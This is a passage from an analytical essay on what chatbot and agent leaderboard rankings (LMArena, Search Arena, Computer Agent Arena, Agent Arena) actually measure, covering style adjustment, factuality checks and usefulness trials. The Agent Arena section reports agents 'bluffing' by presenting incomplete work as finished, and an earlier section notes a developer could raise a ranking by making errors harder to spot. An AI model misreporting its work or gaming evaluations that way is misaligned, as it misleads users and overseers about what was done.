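Much of the dispute over whether style is a bias arises because people don't say which claim they have in mind. A clear layout that pleases the user is part of satisfaction, so it counts toward claim 3. Bold text is irrelevant to claim 4 because it can't make a false sentence true. Length is harder to classify for claim 4, since an answer can be wrong by leaving something out.

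LMSYS planned randomised trials in 2024, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend showing users the same content with and without formatting. Such a trial would show whether formatting changes votes. To find out whether formatting also helps users, researchers would have to test what users understood or managed to do.

### What the adjusted score estimates

An adjusted lead estimates how often voters would choose A over B if the two answers had the same length and the same amount of each kind of formatting. It is not a measure of substance, although LMSYS described its goal as separating style from substance.

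The adjusted score still includes every aspect of style left out of the formula, such as a confident tone. Adding features changes what remains, and the French votes produce a different ranking after the joint adjustment than after an adjustment for formatting alone. If the remainder were called "substance", the meaning of that word would depend on which features the analyst had included. LMArena later described style and sentiment control as breaking preference down into components, one of which was helpfulness. That is a better description of the method, because the adjusted score still measures preference.

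The adjustment also gives voters no new information. If both letters are 300 words long and have no headings, the driver still can't tell which one gives the right deadline.

The estimate is least reliable for models with very different writing habits. If A nearly always writes three times as much as B, few battles compare answers of equal length, so the adjusted lead depends on the formula being right about a situation that rarely occurs. The adjusted lead also doesn't measure how well A would write if asked to be brief, because a model that does well at 600 words may leave out important things at 200.

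For claim 2 (first-sight preference in a stated population), the unadjusted score is usually the better guide, because users will see the answers as the model writes them. A firm that removes all formatting, perhaps to send answers by text message, has more reason to look at the adjusted score, but should also test the models under its own limits. Comparing the two rankings shows a buyer how much a model's position depends on presentation. Mistral Large 2512 ranked 3rd without the adjustment and 24th when Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting alone. When the gap is that large, the buyer should read some of the model's answers before relying on either rank.

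### One exchange, longer conversations and second looks

Users cast 88.7% of the French votes after a single exchange. The joint analysis gives separate estimates for these votes and for the rest:

| Feature | After one exchange | After two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Headings | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% |
| Vocabulary variety | +16.2% | +13.7% |

The drops for bold text and headings are larger than chance would readily produce, while those for length and vocabulary variety are not. One explanation is that formatting matters most when voters have little else to go on. After several turns, they have also seen whether each model follows instructions, accepts a correction and remembers what they said. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different tasks or may have found the first answers hard to choose between. Allowing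 the effect of formatting to vary by subject left the contrast almost unchanged, but this check can't rule out other differences between the groups.

Scale AI's votes suggest that length still matters to people who are already in a conversation. In its app, an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These are raw win rates, so part of the gap may be due to better models writing more.

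After six exchanges about the letter, the driver has read more text but hasn't posted anything, so a longer conversation is still not the same as longer use. To find out whether preferences last, researchers need the same people to judge the same two answers again later. The French data contain a few conversations with more than one decisive vote, but Zilinskas and colleagues kept only the last vote from each. Comparing the earlier and later votes would be a start, although a later vote isn't blind if the user has already seen the models' names.

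For a cleaner test, the housing charity could ask 100 clients to choose between two unlabelled answers, let them act on the advice, and show them the same pair again a month later. Some would change their minds by chance, which matters little if both sides switch at the same rate. If A first wins 60 votes to 40 and 15% of each side switch, A still wins 57 to 43. But if 15 of A's 60 supporters switch and only 2 of B's 40 do, A loses 47 to 53. If switches were random and equally likely in either direction, a split as uneven as 15 to 2 would occur about once in 400 such trials, so even this small test could reveal that clients' preferences change after they act on the advice.

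## Testing the claim that the preferred model is more correct

Suppose a hundred drivers ask two models how long they have to appeal a parking fine, and only one model gives the right deadline. Their votes will support claim 4 (A is more correct) only if enough of them know or find out which deadline is right and vote on that basis.

### When votes follow correctness

A mistake changes a vote only if the two answers differ in correctness and the voter notices the mistake and cares about it. If both models give the same wrong deadline, the mistake can't affect the vote. If only one is wrong, a driver who doesn't know the rules may see two dates stated with equal confidence. A driver who does spot the mistake may still prefer that answer because the letter is better written, and correct the date by hand.

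To see how much depends on noticing, suppose that A alone is correct on 20% of prompts. On the other 80%, both models are right or both are wrong. B writes more attractively, so A wins only 45% of the votes that presentation decides. Voters who notice an error always vote against it. If they notice half of the errors, A's win rate is

0.20 × (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 45%) + 0.80 × 45% = 50.5%

If they notice a quarter of the errors, it is 47.8%, and the more correct model loses.

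| Errors that voters notice | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.0% |
| A quarter | 47.8% |
| Half | 50.5% |
| Three quarters | 53.3% |
| All | 56.0% |

A is correct 20 percentage points more often in every row, so even when the win rate ranks the two models correctly, it doesn't show how much more correct the better one is.

The calculation also works when each model is sometimes the only correct one. Let a be the share of prompts on which only A is correct, b the share on which only B is correct, w A's win rate when presentation decides, and n the chance that a voter notices an error and votes against it. Then

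W = w + n × [a × (1 − w) − b × w]

If neither model has an advantage in presentation, w is 50% and the formula reduces to W = 50% + n × (a − b) / 2. The model that is correct more often therefore wins more battles, however few errors voters notice. With a at 20%, b at zero and n at 10%, A would win 51% of battles, and the site could detect that lead with enough votes. The best theoretical argument for claim 4 is that inattention alone shrinks a lead without reversing it.

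The argument fails if voters catch one model's mistakes more easily than the other's. Suppose neither model has an advantage in presentation, only A is wrong on 10% of prompts, and only B is wrong on 20%. Voters catch 80% of A's mistakes, which are obvious, but only 20% of B's, which are subtle. A therefore loses 8% of all battles to noticed errors, and B loses 4%. The remaining 88% split evenly, so A's win rate is 48%, although it makes half as many of these mistakes as B. A developer could improve such a model's ranking by making its errors harder to spot.

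### What voters notice

To measure how often voters miss errors, someone has to check the facts that the voters didn't. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale did this for a random sample of 50 conversations from PRISM, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Only 12 had answers with factual claims. In most of the others, people wanted recommendations, such as recipes or cities to visit, or talked about their feelings, politics or morals. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes.

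Twelve answers are too few to estimate an error rate, because nine out of 12 is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The chatbots in PRISM are also several generations old. The kinds of error are more informative. Most were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. Some were false statistics that also appear in reputable reference works. Two concerned health, including an answer that understated how many women die from pregnancy in the United States. Few users would catch errors like these without looking them up.

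What users know or believe can strongly affect whether they vote for the correct answer. One PRISM participant, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. A voter like the second distorts the ranking more than an inattentive one, because someone with a mistaken belief votes against the correct answer.

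Experts who recognise an error may still value the answer. In *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* (2024), Collins, Jiang and colleagues asked people ranging from undergraduates to mathematics professors to work on proofs with three early chatbots, including GPT-4, and to rate the answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. The two ratings generally rose together, but participants found some incorrect answers helpful. A flawed proof can suggest an approach that a mathematician knows how to repair, whereas a driver who is given the wrong deadline gets no such benefit unless they know it is wrong.

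Citations could make errors easier to notice, since a voter can follow the link and read the source. Miroyan and colleagues tested whether votes on Search Arena, which compares models that search the web, reflect such checking. They took about 780 conversations, collected more than 20,000 of the cited web pages, and had an AI model label whether each page supported the claim it was cited for, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They then added the number of citations with each label to the Bradley–Terry model.

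Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. With either coefficient, a model one unit ahead on the normalised scale would win about 57% of comparisons with an otherwise equal model. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users may respond to the mere presence of citations. The analysis shows only an association, and a claim can be true even if the page cited for it is irrelevant. Still, if voters routinely opened the links, we would expect the coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations to differ more.

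Researchers who judge answers about scientific literature seem more discriminating. *SciArena* (2025) describes a platform where such voters prefer relevant, correctly attributed citations and mark down contradicting ones (coefficient −0.154). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of that platform's comparisons, made by 102 researchers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one with more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. A second dataset of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhDs showed the same preferences, and these annotators also penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

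Both the researchers and the Search Arena voters had access to the cited sources, so expertise and motivation are likely reasons for the difference, although the questions also differed. For claim 4, a vote from someone who knows the subject should count more than a vote from someone who doesn't. But even these results don't measure truth directly, because a correctly attributed citation can support an outdated or mistaken claim.

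### Arena's factuality ranking

On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with an automated fact check. It is available for the Text Arena and Search Arena, but visitors have to switch it on.

1. Arena draws a random sample of battles.
2. It splits each answer into separate claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to verify on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, while "The current president is doing a good job" does not.
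3. AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using claims whose truth it has already established.
4. Arena averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins on facts, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win.

In symbols, if t_A and t_B are the two averages, A's factual result is

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t_A − t_B) / T))

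where Arena sets T so that the factual results vary as much as the human votes do. Equal averages give 0.5, which counts as a tie.

Some answers contain no checkable claims, so the method needs rules for them.

| Checkable claims | Result on facts |
|---|---|
| In both answers | The averages decide |
| In one answer, true overall | Tie |
| In one answer, false overall | The answer with the false claims loses |
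| In neither answer | The battle doesn't count towards factuality |

A model therefore never loses on factual accuracy by making no claims. Arena relies on the votes to penalise models that avoid making claims, since users rarely like uninformative answers.

By the launch, Arena had labelled over 2 million claims, including more than 1.3 million from about 130,000 Text Arena battles and more than 700,000 from about 40,000 Search Arena battles. At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles and 88% of the search battles. Text Arena answers averaged five claims, 87% of them true, and Search Arena answers averaged nearly ten, 89% of them true.

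These figures suggest that the two answers often differ in correctness, which is the first condition. If errors were spread evenly and independently, half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. But errors probably cluster in answers to difficult questions, so more answers would be free of them. Many of the errors may also be trivial. Models were most accurate in mathematics and least accurate on legal and government matters.

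### Which models rose and fell

Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as Arena gave facts more weight. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. Most open-source models also fell, though Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hy3 did not.

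Newer versions weren't always more factual. The Gemini 2.5 series remained the most factual of the Gemini models even after its successors came out. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the most factual Opus model until version 4.8. The Grok 4.1 models were much less factual than the original Grok 4. Later versions recovered, but one of them, Grok 4.3, was far less popular with voters.

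Preference scores rose over time for nearly every provider's models, but factuality improved steadily only for OpenAI's. A developer's rising Arena score is therefore weak evidence that its models make fewer false claims.

Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality, and called the two "largely orthogonal". This is the most direct evidence against treating the ordinary ranking as a ranking of factual accuracy. Arena doesn't report how often voters chose the less factual of two answers, a figure that would test claim 4 in individual battles. The correlation between models' scores could be weak even if voters usually voted against false claims, as long as other qualities varied more between models and affected votes more.

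### What the factuality check leaves out

Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the verification "very pedantic" and warns that it may not match what people find most useful. For example, it favours a short answer that is entirely true over an informative one that is 90% true, but Arena thinks people would choose the short answer only when the stakes were extremely high.

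Averaging also weights every claim equally. A letter that makes ten claims and gets only the deadline wrong scores 90%. A rival letter that makes only two claims, with the right deadline but the wrong year for a regulation, scores 50%. The first letter wins on facts, although it would cause the driver to miss the appeal.

The method also misses omissions, since a letter that fails to mention a document makes no claim about it to check. Nor does it test whether a program runs or an agent completes its task. Arena measures the average truth of the claims a model makes, so the result covers only part of correctness.

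The checkers are AI systems, and Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. But in September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Those judges were choosing between answers, and a checker that consults the web has less room for favouritism. Still, if the checkers and one of the models being compared come from the same family, they may make the same factual errors. Adjusting the probabilities can make them accurate on average but still leave one family with an advantage. A careful buyer would want people to check a sample of claims from each provider's models before concluding that OpenAI's are the most truthful.

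### What the choice of a weight concedes

Arena fits one score per model to the votes and the factual results together. Let λ be the weight on facts, with 0% meaning votes alone and 100% meaning facts alone. For two models, and leaving aside a small technical penalty, the fitted win rate works out as

(1 − λ) × A's share of the votes + λ × A's average result on facts

The weight given to facts can determine which model comes first. Suppose A wins 55% of the votes against B but averages 40% on facts. With the default weight of 25%, A's combined score is 51.25%, and its lead on the Arena scale shrinks from 35 points to 9. The models tie when facts count for a third, and B leads by 17 points when they count for half.

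Arena gives factuality a 25% weight because that is enough to keep models with poor factuality from reaching the top while still respecting what users prefer. This is a judgement about which models deserve to rank highly. A pharmacy would want more weight on factuality and a publisher of children's stories less, but visitors can't change the weight. Its effect also depends on T, which sets the scale of the factual results. With a smaller T, small differences in factuality would produce bigger wins, so the same 25% could move models further in the ranking.

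Arena added a weight for a separate correctness check, which implies that votes alone don't reward correctness enough. Arena explains that fact-checking by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect factuality. The default ranking gives the check no weight, so correctness affects that ranking only to the extent that voters noticed it and cared about it.

Arena also presents the check as a more direct way to deal with stylish answers that hide errors than adjusting for style. Looking for the errors themselves avoids having to decide how much of the style is a bias.

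The combined score is no longer a win rate, so a 50-point lead doesn't mean that 57% of voters preferred the leader. It isn't a measure of factual accuracy either, because votes still make up three quarters of it. The right scores for testing claim 4 are the ones that give facts a weight of 100%, which Arena also calculates. These are less precise, because far fewer battles have factual results than have votes.

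### Evidence that votes do carry information about correctness

Votes appear to follow correctness more closely when users ask for facts. Miroyan and colleagues entered two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Text Arena, one with web search and one without, and turned off citations so that they couldn't influence the votes. Over all 544 battles, the version with search won 143, lost 156 and tied 245. But on prompts that asked for a fact, voters preferred the version with search, by a margin that chance would produce only about once in 80 tests.

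Web search also greatly improved the Gemini models' accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short questions with known answers. So voters chose the version with search on the prompts where search was most likely to make an answer more correct. This preference didn't show in the overall result because the two versions were about equally popular on all other prompts combined. Extra length also had less effect on votes for factual prompts in Search Arena (a coefficient of 0.16, compared with 0.33 for all prompts). So for a buyer who cares about facts, votes on factual questions are better evidence than the overall ranking.

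In a broader comparison with benchmarks, the unadjusted French ranking of Zilinskas and colleagues has a rank correlation of about 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI examined 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of about 0.73 between pairs of them, so the votes agree with the index about as well as one benchmark typically agrees with another. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the votes do, because an index that combines many benchmarks should be less noisy than a single test, and therefore easier to agree with.

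This result is compatible with Arena's weak correlation between votes and factuality because capability benchmarks mostly test whether a model can solve difficult problems, while Arena's check tests whether the claims in its answers are true. A model could solve harder problems than other models and also give longer answers with more false details.

The correlation across a long list of models can also be high when the order at the top is wrong. Suppose 100 models rank the same by votes as by correctness, except that the top ten are reversed. The rank correlation is still 0.998, but the most popular model is only the tenth most correct, and the vote ranking is wrong for every pair within the top ten.

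Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from large differences between old and new models. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period tend to agree. One benchmark in its comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5. Another covers only models released since December 2024, and over such a short period two benchmarks may rank some models differently. A benchmark that can tell a 2019 model from a 2025 one may still not reliably separate two models released in the same month.

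The same thing happens with votes if each Arena score combines a part that reflects correctness and a part that doesn't, such as tone. Suppose the part unrelated to correctness varies between models with a standard deviation of 40 points. Model A will almost certainly have a higher total than B if it is 200 points ahead on correctness, but only about 64% of the time if it is 20 points ahead. Models near the top also tend to be those that benefited from tone, so their scores are likely to overstate their correctness.

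A ranking by votes may reveal little about how correct the top-ranked models are. For example, Miroyan and colleagues tested ten search models on the same 500 SimpleQA questions.

| Model | Average win rate | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 90.6% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro, high search setting | 66.6% | 91.8% |
| Sonar Pro, high search setting | 63.7% | 93.2% |
| Sonar Reasoning | 60.1% | 92.6% |
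| Sonar Pro | 57.5% | 92.6% |
| Sonar | 55.8% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.7% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o Search, high search setting | 34.8% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 29.3% | 91.2% |

The correlation between win rate and accuracy was 0.58. Among pairs of models with different accuracy, the votes and the benchmark gave the same order for 30 pairs and opposite orders for 13. Among the five most popular models, they gave the same order for two pairs and opposite orders for seven. GPT-4o mini Search came last with voters but scored slightly higher on the benchmark questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first with voters.

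These reversals don't show that voters prefer inaccurate models, because all ten models scored between 89% and 93%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way on each score. The best model answered only 13 more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro. With search switched on, SimpleQA was too easy to separate them. Someone choosing between leading models for factual work needs harder questions, preferably from their own field, on which the candidates' scores clearly differ.

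## Testing the claim that the preferred model is more useful for a task

A letter with no false statements can still waste an adviser's time if checking it takes longer than writing one from scratch. Claim 5 (A is more useful for a task) therefore depends both on whether A is correct and on how the work would have gone without A.

### Usefulness as a difference in outcome

Let Y_A be the value of a job done with model A, minus the time and money it took, and let Y_0 be the same quantity for the alternative. The usefulness of A is

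U(A) = E[Y_A − Y_0]

where the average runs over the tasks that the user needs done. Whoever makes the claim has to name the alternative. It could be writing by hand, filling in a template or using the model that the office already pays for. A may be well worth having compared with one of these and a waste of money compared with another.

Suppose an adviser at the housing charity takes 40 minutes to write an appeal letter without a model. Model A's draft makes ten factual points, and model B's makes three. Most advisers who see both drafts prefer A's, but they then have to check the points it makes.

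| Minutes per letter | By hand | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, or prompting and reading | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| Checking facts | 0 | 24 | 8 |
| Rewriting | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 34 | 21 |

Model A, the preferred model, saves 6 minutes per letter compared with writing by hand, and the other model saves 19. If one in ten of A's letters goes out with a mistake that takes 90 minutes to correct, A's average time per letter rises by 9 minutes, and using it takes 3 minutes longer than writing by hand.

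A preference between two answers leaves out every part of this calculation. Visitors to Arena can't vote for doing the job themselves. The closest option is "Both are bad", but an answer can be good and still not be worth the effort. Voters don't have to check anything, and they vote before the council has replied. Even a vote that perfectly reflected outcomes would show only that U(A) − U(B) is positive. Both models could still be worse than working by hand, because the value of that alternative cancels out when one model's usefulness is subtracted from the other's.

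People who are asked how much time a model saved them can only guess how long the task would have taken with the alternative. An adviser who wrote a letter with A, for example, never finds out how long the same letter would have taken without it. Measuring the difference requires assigning comparable tasks at random to the model and the alternative, and timing both.

### When voters watch the work

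Votes might reflect usefulness more closely if voters could watch the model do the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Computer Agent Arena* with AI agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. The team includes Ion Stoica and Wei-Lin Chiang, who also built the original Arena.

A user sets up a Windows or Ubuntu desktop, perhaps by uploading a file or opening a website, and writes a task, such as posting a CV to a jobs channel on Slack. Two unnamed agents attempt it on identical virtual computers. The user watches recordings of both attempts side by side, picks the better attempt or declares a tie, and marks each as correct or incorrect. After removing duplicates, off-topic requests and very weak agents, Wang and colleagues had 2,201 votes on 12 agents from 1,058 people. More than three quarters of the voters were paid participants from Prolific.

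| Agent | Score | Attempts that users marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,167 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,140 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1,092 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1,064 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1,043 | 41.8% |
| OpenCUA | 1,023 | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,023 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1,002 | 34.3% |
| o4-mini | 895 | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 895 | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 837 | 8.6% |
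| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 11.8% |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.98, and Wang and colleagues conclude that correctness is the main reason people prefer one agent to another. This is the best evidence for claim 5. When people set their own task and watch two agents attempt it, they prefer the agents that complete tasks more often.

The correlation is so high partly because the agents' success rates differ so much, with the best agent succeeding about six times as often as the worst. Among the top three, success rates span only 2.4 percentage points, but scores span 75 points, enough for the leader to win about 61% of its battles against the third. Chance may account for part of the gap in scores. The rest must come from something other than how often users marked the attempts correct.

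The same person also supplied both judgements, and someone who liked an agent may have been readier to mark its work correct. The labels weren't arbitrary, though. Wang and colleagues had three other people label 100 of the recordings. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78 for correctness and 0.72 for preference. But those annotators watched the same kind of recording, and nobody had to use the finished spreadsheet in later work.

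Speed is part of usefulness, but the votes barely reflected it. In battles where users marked both agents correct, neither the number of steps nor the delay consistently affected which one they chose. A person watching two recordings has no deadline, but an assistant who posts fifty CVs a day would care a great deal about saving a minute on each.

Users also gave agents credit for how they went about the job. Wang and colleagues looked closely at 100 selected cases and found that people sometimes preferred an agent that had failed if it had clearly understood the request, got part of the way or tried to correct itself. Agents that stopped to ask the user one or two questions won more often than agents that asked none or many. The votes don't distinguish partial progress that might help, such as half a letter for an adviser, from partial progress that could be worse than none, such as half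 a bank transfer.

A scripted test isn't necessarily better evidence than a vote. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, completed 60.1% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark whose tasks and checks researchers wrote in advance, but users marked only 41.8% of its attempts correct. The users' figure is based on about 110 votes, with a margin of error of roughly nine points, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues say that the agent often used code on everyday tasks where clicking would have worked better. For someone with everyday tasks, the users' opinions were probably more informative than objective checks on the researchers' tasks.

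The last row of the table is the most relevant to the Text Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that both LMArena's visitors and HUMAINE's participants liked most for chat, finished last at operating a computer. Wang and colleagues used developers' own agent software where it was available and a standard version otherwise, which may have put general models like Gemini at a disadvantage. Even so, popularity in chat would have been a poor basis for choosing an office agent.

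### How Agent Arena ranks without battles

In June 2026 Arena introduced a ranking of agents that doesn't use pairwise votes. People bring their own work to Arena's Agent Mode, where the main language model, called the orchestrator, decides which tools to call. In one week they set 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code, 10.8% research and 10.6% planning.

1. When a session begins, Arena draws the orchestrator at random. The method also allows it to randomise other components, such as the tools or the instructions that surround the model, but the launch ranking varied only the orchestrator.
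2. Arena scores the session on five signals, which include the user's approval and the agent's errors.
3. For each signal, it estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with the average model.
4. It averages these effects over the signals and calls the result "net improvement".

If Y is the outcome of a session on one signal and there are K models in the comparison, the effect of model m is

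effect(m) = E[Y | m] − (1/K) × Σ E[Y | k]

where the sum runs over all K models. Arena reweights the sessions to allow for how often it drew each model, and gives recent sessions more weight.

Drawing the model at random gives better evidence than comparing the records of ordinary products. Users who choose their own models might save the strongest one for their hardest jobs, and it would then appear to fail more often than a weak model that handled only easy ones. With a random draw, every model gets a similar mix of users and jobs, so differences in the average outcome beyond chance come from the models.

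A claim of usefulness needs a stated alternative. The formula compares each agent with the average model in the pool, not with working without an agent. The top-ranked agent's net improvement would therefore be positive even if using it took a programmer an hour longer than writing the code without it.

The alternative also changes as Arena adds and retires models. Suppose three models succeed in 80%, 70% and 60% of sessions. Their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. If Arena retires the weakest, the average becomes 75%, and the best model's effect falls to +5 although it works as well as before. Arena (2026) reports that on 13 August, Claude Opus 5 on its "High" reasoning setting led 49 models with a net improvement of 12.19%. A later Arena table gave Claude Opus 5.5, on "Max", 20.35%. The newer model may well be better, but the difference between the two figures doesn't measure by how much,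 because Arena changed the pool and some of the signals in between.

### Outcomes or reactions

These are the five signals as Arena defined them at launch. Bash is a program for typing commands to a computer.

| Signal | What Arena counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last press of "approve" or "disapprove" in a task | User |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether messages of praise outnumber complaints | User |
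| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | User |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needs after one fails | Computer |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

None of the five directly measures the quality of the finished work. Three are users' reactions. The other two don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they describe how the agent worked. A command can fail twice before the agent produces the right spreadsheet, or run without errors and add up the wrong column.

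The reactions are still better evidence of usefulness than first-look judgements between two chat answers. The user has brought a real job and may have opened the website or played the game before pressing "approve". Someone who writes "this is broken" has usually tried it. Each user also judges one agent's work on its own, so the verdict doesn't depend on which other agent's work appeared beside it. The kind of rise in standards that Chen and colleagues found needn't favour any model, because users judge all the models over the same weeks.

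But as in battles, users can react only to what they notice. Arena reports that agents occasionally present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing" and now counts in a separate Alignment Index. Suppose A completes 70 tasks out of 100 and reports that it failed the other 30. B completes 65 and presents 20 of its failures as finished work, which users believe in half of those cases. If users approve everything they believe to be finished, B gets 75 approvals to A's 70. Random assignment gives both models similar users, but it doesn't correct for the failures those users miss.

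Averaging the signals can also rank a model above the average model even though it finishes fewer jobs. For example, a model whose effect is +12 on praise, −4 on confirmed success and zero on the other three signals has an average effect of +1.6. Users who enjoy working with a pleasant agent might accept that tradeoff, but a firm waiting for the finished work probably wouldn't.

Two of the original signals also weakened the random comparison. Steerability initially covered only the corrections users made, and bash recovery covered only sessions in which a command had failed. Suppose users correct A in 10 of 100 sessions and it fixes 5 of the mistakes, while they correct B in 40 of 100 sessions and it fixes 32. B scores 80% and A scores 50%, although A needs a quarter as many corrections and leaves fewer mistakes unfixed (5 against 8). The random draw made the two sets of 100 sessions alike,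 but the sessions that went wrong may differ, because A may have failed only on the hardest jobs.

Arena acknowledged this and corrected both signals in the autumn. Since 30 September, steerability has covered every turn that Arena can judge, so a model gains by getting things right the first time. On 12 October, Arena replaced bash recovery with bash reliability, which counts failures per command. It also began using an AI judge to detect failures, because the old rules had counted some empty searches as errors and missed real errors. Many models' standings changed as a result. Arena announced further changes to the signals and their definitions on 18 November.

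Downloads are another possible kind of signal. Users saved more than 50,000 files in the same week, about one for every three tasks. Saving a file suggests that the user expected to need it, so it is stronger evidence of usefulness than a compliment. But saving takes almost no effort, and the file's usefulness is only tested later, when a colleague opens it or a customer visits the site.

### Comparing the agent and chat rankings

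Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November ranks 69 agents by task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability across 1,064,228 sessions. Only five models, with the same reasoning settings, were in the top fifteen of both this index and that day's Text Arena ranking.

| Model and setting | Text Arena rank | Coding Index rank | Median cost per coding task | Median time |
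|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 7 | $2.17 | 17 min |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3 | 4 | $4.55 | 13 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 5 | $4.71 | 9 min |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | 1 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 9 | 10 | $16.98 | 30 min |

The two rankings put five of the ten pairs of models in the same order and five in opposite orders, which is what unrelated rankings would give on average. The five models were chosen because they do well in both tables, so they can't show how the rankings compare further down. But OpenAI's results also suggest that the rankings differ. It had six of the top fifteen entries in the Coding Index and none of the top fifteen in the Text Arena.

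The rankings differ in the work they test as well as in their method, so the weakness of votes shouldn't be blamed for all of the disagreement between them. Gemini 4 Carbon also leads the Text Arena's votes on software and IT, so subject matter doesn't explain its lower place among coding agents. But answering a question about code is a different task from building a program over many steps. Rankings also vary widely between task categories within Agent Arena, where the method stays the same. In August, according to Arena, Claude Opus 4.7 (High) ranked eighth among agents overall and third on chat tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna ranked more than twenty places lower on chat than on code.

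Someone choosing a coding agent in November 2026 would learn little from the order of the leading models in the Text Arena. This may be because voters judge too quickly or because they judge a different kind of work, but which it is may not matter much to a buyer.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Coding Index by 107 points, but on task completion alone it comes second, with 1,338 points to Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max)'s 1,346. Its overall lead must therefore come from the other signals, such as praise and smooth handling of corrections. A median task costs $33.11 with Fable 5.2 and $8.38 with Sonnet 5.5. If a firm values a programmer's time at $60 an hour, Fable 5.2 would have to save about 25 minutes more per task to justify the difference. Fewer corrections might save that much, but the index doesn't measure users' time.

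Arena usefully publishes costs next to its scores. Later tasks in a session cost more, according to its August post, because the agent has to process everything that came before. Users stay longer with models they like, so a simple average would make popular models look expensive. Arena therefore counts at most the first three tasks of each session. Some differences in score look small next to the differences in cost. In August, GPT 5.6 Luna's net improvement was 4.28% at $0.04 a task, against 12.19% at $1.78 for the leading model. A user with thousands of routine jobs could reasonably choose Luna and spend part of the savings on checking its work.

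### Timing the work itself

The housing charity could assign models at random, as Agent Arena does, and add the option of writing by hand, which Agent Arena lacks. For each new appeal, a random number would decide whether the adviser uses A, B or neither. The adviser would record the minutes until the letter goes out, including time spent checking it, and the charity would add the council's decision when it arrives. If advisers chose for themselves, they might write the hardest letters by hand, which would make both models look faster than they are.

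The number of letters needed depends on which outcome is measured. If writing times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, about 140 letters in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a five-minute difference between two groups. Detecting a rise in successful appeals from 50% to 55% with the same chance takes about 1,560 letters in each group. A small office could find out within months which model saves time, but it may never handle enough appeals to find out which model leads to more successful ones.

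The charity could also ask its advisers to estimate the time saved before it shows them the records. If they think A saves ten minutes a letter and the records show two, the charity will know how much to trust their impressions when the next model comes out.

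## Testing the claim that the preferred model better serves its users' interests

A timed trial can show which model helps a driver finish an appeal letter sooner, but not whether the driver should have appealed. Claim 6 (A better serves its users' interests) also depends on whether appealing was the right choice, which may not be known for months after the vote.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

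AI developers mean more by "helpful" than "well liked". In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic called an assistant aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They described a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for information it lacks and redirects ill-informed requests. For example, it might suggest another approach to someone who asks how to build a website in assembly language, which would be very laborious. An honest assistant gives accurate information and admits uncertainty, and a harmless one won't help with dangerous acts.

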